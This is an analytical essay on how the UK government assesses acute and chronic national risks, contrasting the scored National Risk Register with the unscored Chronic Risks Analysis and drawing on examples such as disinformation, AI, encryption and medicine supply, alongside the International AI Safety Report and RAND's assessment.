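|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
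| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | More than 25% |

Officials also rate the impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They consider seven kinds of harm, including those to human welfare, essential services and the economy, and the most severe consequences determine the score. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen gets 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The 2026 register contains 95 risks, and the common scale lets a hospital or a local council see which of them deserve most of its attention.

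The scale suits emergency planning, but it could hide a slow change. If declining public health services raised the chance of a pandemic from 6% to 24%, the likelihood score would stay at 4, while a rise from 4.9% to 5.1% would move it from 3 to 4. A disaster that becomes likely only in the 2040s also falls outside the five-year period until shortly before it happens.

The scores also cannot distinguish an existential catastrophe from other very severe disasters. The impact scale stops at 5, so a pandemic that killed half a million people and one that killed everybody would get the same rating. Officials would probably never rate the second pandemic, because they exclude such extremes from their scenarios.

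### Why the slow risks have no scores

The Cabinet Office left chronic risks out of the 2023 National Risk Register. Its *About the National Risk Register* explains that this would make the register more usable for people who prepare for emergencies, and that chronic risks needed a separate process. Professional Security called it a shame that the new edition had no update on climate change, antimicrobial resistance and AI, given how serious they were. The UK Government published the separate assessment, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in July 2025. It covers 26 long-term challenges that "erode our economy, community, way of life and/or national security".

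The UK Government says only that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes the usual probabilistic assessments less effective. Disinformation, for example, already exists, so the chance that it will occur in the next five years is 100%, as it is for nearly everything else on the list. To get a useful number, officials would have to define an event, such as trust in the news falling below 25% by 2030, and the probability would depend on the threshold they chose.

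Extrapolating past trends doesn't solve the problem. The share of people in the UK who trust the news fell from 51% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. At that rate, it would reach zero in about 2038, which nobody expects.

These are good reasons to drop the likelihood score, but they don't apply to impact in the same way. Officials could have described how bad each problem would be after ten or twenty years if nobody acted, and rated the result on the scale they use for emergencies. The ratings would have been rough, but without them the entries for foodborne disease and artificial intelligence have much the same form, and a reader can't tell which the government considers more serious.

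### From evidence to a map of links

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science used a three-part method. They began by reviewing the literature on each risk and asking officials and academics to challenge their conclusions.

To consider how the risks might develop, the assessors used existing government scenarios or held workshops to write new ones. They recommend a similar exercise to businesses, in which a group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short stories about how they might combine. The group then traces the consequences of the most challenging story over twenty years and works out what it could do about them. In one of their examples, AI helps criminals write ransomware, companies try to hire more security staff, and a shortage of skilled workers leaves many companies exposed.

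This is close to what Kasirzadeh did with her 2040 scenario, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses. A workshop can reveal a combination that no single department would have considered, but it can't show how likely it is.

Finally, officials mapped how the chronic risks affect each other and the acute risks in the register. An arrow on the map can mean that one risk either worsens or eases another. The dominance of global technology companies affects 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affect it. The UK Government concludes that progress on other problems would do little to reduce this dominance, so separate measures are needed to address it.

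However, the number of arrows is a poor guide to importance, because an arrow for a few extra frauds counts the same as one for help with a biological weapon. The count also depends on how officials divide up the subject. If they had split animal diseases into separate entries for farm and wild animals, every risk that affects both would have gained an arrow without becoming more dangerous.

The map can also omit connections between points that officials made separately. In the entry on AI, officials warn that automation could reduce income tax revenue. In the entry on technology companies, they warn that a few dominant companies could threaten to leave unless governments agreed to low taxes and less regulation. Together, these warnings make up most of the argument about taxation in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is that a state that no longer relies on taxing wages has to please the companies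 that fund it. But the arrows between the two entries show who pays for AI models and who owns them, and neither entry covers what would happen to voters.

### The entry on disinformation

The entry on disinformation (false information spread deliberately) and misinformation (false information spread by mistake) is an example of the method's results.

Officials say that hostile actors, some backed by foreign states, have long used disinformation to promote their agendas or weaken another country. They attribute the spread of false information to political polarisation, weak digital skills and the move from newspapers and television to social media, where algorithms favour posts that get a reaction over accurate ones. They also say foreign actors almost certainly tried to interfere in the 2019 general election. They link false information to growing mistrust of institutions and cite the fall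 in trust in the news, but that fall took place over eight years that included Brexit and a pandemic, so it could have many causes.

In the short term, officials expect that AI may make convincing fakes easier to produce, and that people may turn to sources they already trust. They are less certain about the longer term. People could lose trust and withdraw from democratic life, or refuse vaccines because they no longer believe experts. But better media literacy could also make people more critical of what they read and increase their trust in factual reporting. The entry does not give probabilities for these outcomes or identify signs that would show which one was happening.

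Two of the links lead to acute risks. False rumours about an outbreak of animal disease could help it spread, and people who distrust the authorities could hamper the response to a flood. If the emergency services told 10,000 people to leave their homes and 95% went, 500 would stay behind. If distrust lowered the figure to 80%, 2,000 would stay behind, and rescuers would have four times as many people to reach. In this way a slow loss of trust acts as a risk factor. The map shows that such a link exists but not how strong it is.

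The example mitigations are the Online Safety Act, which makes companies remove illegal false information, a taskforce against interference in British democracy, and extra money for the BBC World Service. The World Service broadcasts mainly to other countries, so it is unlikely to restore trust at home. The other two might reduce the number of lies in circulation, but they would do nothing about people who distrust the government because it has misled them.

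### Whose security?

The 26 risks include "state threats", which the UK Government defines as the actions of foreign governments, but the list does not include the possibility that the British state might erode its own citizens' rights.

The nearest entry covers the growing collection of human biological data, such as DNA and health records. Officials acknowledge that misuse could affect people's right to privacy, and they mention biometric surveillance and genetic discrimination. In the links they draw to other risks, though, the surveillance is by hostile states that hack into health service databases. The link to organised crime is that more data may lead to more arrests. Officials also note that collecting the data may spread misinformation about "UK population control". Many such rumours would be false, but the map has no arrow for a future government actually misusing the data.

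The UK Government lists end-to-end encryption as one of 26 risks, but has published assessments of only the other 25 because it was still reviewing this one. Such encryption scrambles messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them, which protects criminals as well as journalists, their sources and political opponents. A footnote mentions the implications of encryption for national security and public safety, but not for privacy. The list does not include the opposite risk, that weaker encryption would make everybody easier to watch. That risk would matter more for the survival of a dictatorship, since software can't search officials' messages for signs of doubt unless it can read them.

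An ordinary explanation for the omission is that the analysis is meant to help businesses, charities and public bodies plan for the future, and civil servants are badly placed to warn the public about their own ministers. Courts, Parliament and the press have that job. So a danger's absence from the list is no evidence that it is small. The state-owned Post Office, for example, relied for many years on faulty accounting software to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches. V-Dem, which is independent of the British government, counted the UK among the countries where democracy had newly begun to decline in 2025. An assessment of what the state does to its citizens' rights would have to come from a similarly independent body.

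### An international report and an American one

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by over 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes slow harms from AI under "systemic risks". It uses the term for harms from the wide use of AI across society, whereas the EU's definition depends on what the most advanced models can do. The report covers two such risks, to labour markets and to human autonomy.

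Bengio and his colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment at the time, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI. On autonomy, they were concerned that people who rely on AI may think less critically and accept its mistakes. They cite a study in which doctors became worse at finding tumours without AI after using it for several months. Researchers can repeat this kind of measurement to see whether the loss grows or people recover. The British analysis mostly lacks such measurements.

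However, the doctors lost a skill rather than a right. The 2025 edition also treated privacy and the concentration of the AI market as systemic risks, but neither has its own section under that heading in the 2026 edition. The report also cannot oblige any government to respond.

A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic risks. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the American government, published it in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers six dangers: artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, rapid and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. The list could include both fast and slow dangers because the test was how much they might harm civilisation, not whether they called for an emergency response.

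RAND assesses its risks on a common scale, which Britain no longer does, but its list of six is much shorter. Loss of trust and loss of rights are not on it. RAND does consider that AI could destabilise governments and economies or disempower people, but only as part of the danger from AI. The law also narrows the subject by defining an existential risk as one that could result in human extinction. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe but not the law's.

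### What Britain lost by dividing the list

The separate analysis gave officials a method that suits slow problems, and they would have learned little by assigning disinformation a five-year probability. But the division makes it hard to compare the two kinds of risk, even where the losses are in money. Suppose a slow rise in fraud costs £1 billion a year, and an emergency with a 3% chance in the next five years would cost £20 billion. Over those five years, the expected cost is £5 billion for the fraud and £600 million for the emergency, but only the emergency would have a score.

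Chronic risks also lack a clear owner. Each acute risk has a government department that must assess it and plan for it. For the catastrophic ones, the UK Government (2025) describes boards that meet regularly, central response plans, and thresholds at which the Cabinet Office takes charge. It presents its analysis of chronic risks as a way to build understanding and support planning. Several departments work on disinformation, but the entry on it doesn't assign responsibility to any of them, and the mitigations are only examples that "may not represent current government policy".

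The government updates its assessment of acute risks on a rolling basis, but plans to publish a new analysis of chronic risks before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. The current entry on AI would then be four years old.

### What the government has done since

The clearest use of the analysis is in the register itself, where departments responsible for an acute risk must now show at every update how chronic risks make it worse. This requirement could put numbers on the map's arrows, for example if a department estimated how many people would ignore a flood warning. But it covers slow damage only where that damage contributes to an emergency, so a gradual loss of rights that never led to one would not change any score.

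The 2026 register also has a new entry on interference in the democratic process. Its examples, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, include attacks on election infrastructure, intimidation of voters and the "deterioration of the online information space". The last is a slow process, so someone in government is now responsible for part of a chronic risk. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, the government had announced tougher checks on company donations and a cap on overseas donations the week before.

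There is little other sign that the Chronic Risks Analysis led to action. In *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a report on the first year of its resilience plan, the Cabinet Office warns that deepfakes threaten to divide communities and lower trust in public institutions, and promises to "continue to explore" the challenges. The report's table of progress on assessing risk contains no step specific to the Chronic Risks Analysis.

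The Cabinet Office reports progress on two of the slow problems in the analysis. After an assessment of how biodiversity loss could harm national security, the government commissioned three years of research into indicators and early warning systems. For critical minerals, it wants to meet 10% of British demand from domestic production and 20% from recycling, and to get no more than 60% of any one mineral from a single country. Both steps might have happened without the analysis, but they show that a government can set targets for a slow risk, or look for warning signs, without first estimating its probability.

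In November 2026 a House of Lords committee criticised the UK's emergency planning. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks and Major Crises* reports its finding that plans too often deal with one emergency at a time, although a cyberattack could lead to a power cut and then to empty shops. Some of the weaknesses the committee described had grown slowly. Years of pressure on costs had reduced the country's capacity to make medicines, and The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026) adds that its last antibiotics plant closed in 2025. Many purchases of cheaper foreign medicine, none of them an emergency in itself, had together left Britain less able to make its own medicines in a pandemic.

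The committee wants a cabinet minister with sole responsibility for resilience, and a national strategy within six months. The Cabinet Office replied that it would review the recommendations. A minister could take responsibility for the chronic risks, but would also need a way to tell when one was getting worse. The government already surveys the public every year about risk and preparedness. If the survey asked people whether they would leave home when the authorities told them to, the government could require a department to explain the decline and respond once the share saying yes fell to a set level. It would not have to predict when people would stop trusting the authorities. The government is already reviewing how it assesses acute risks and plans to apply the lessons from 2027 onwards.
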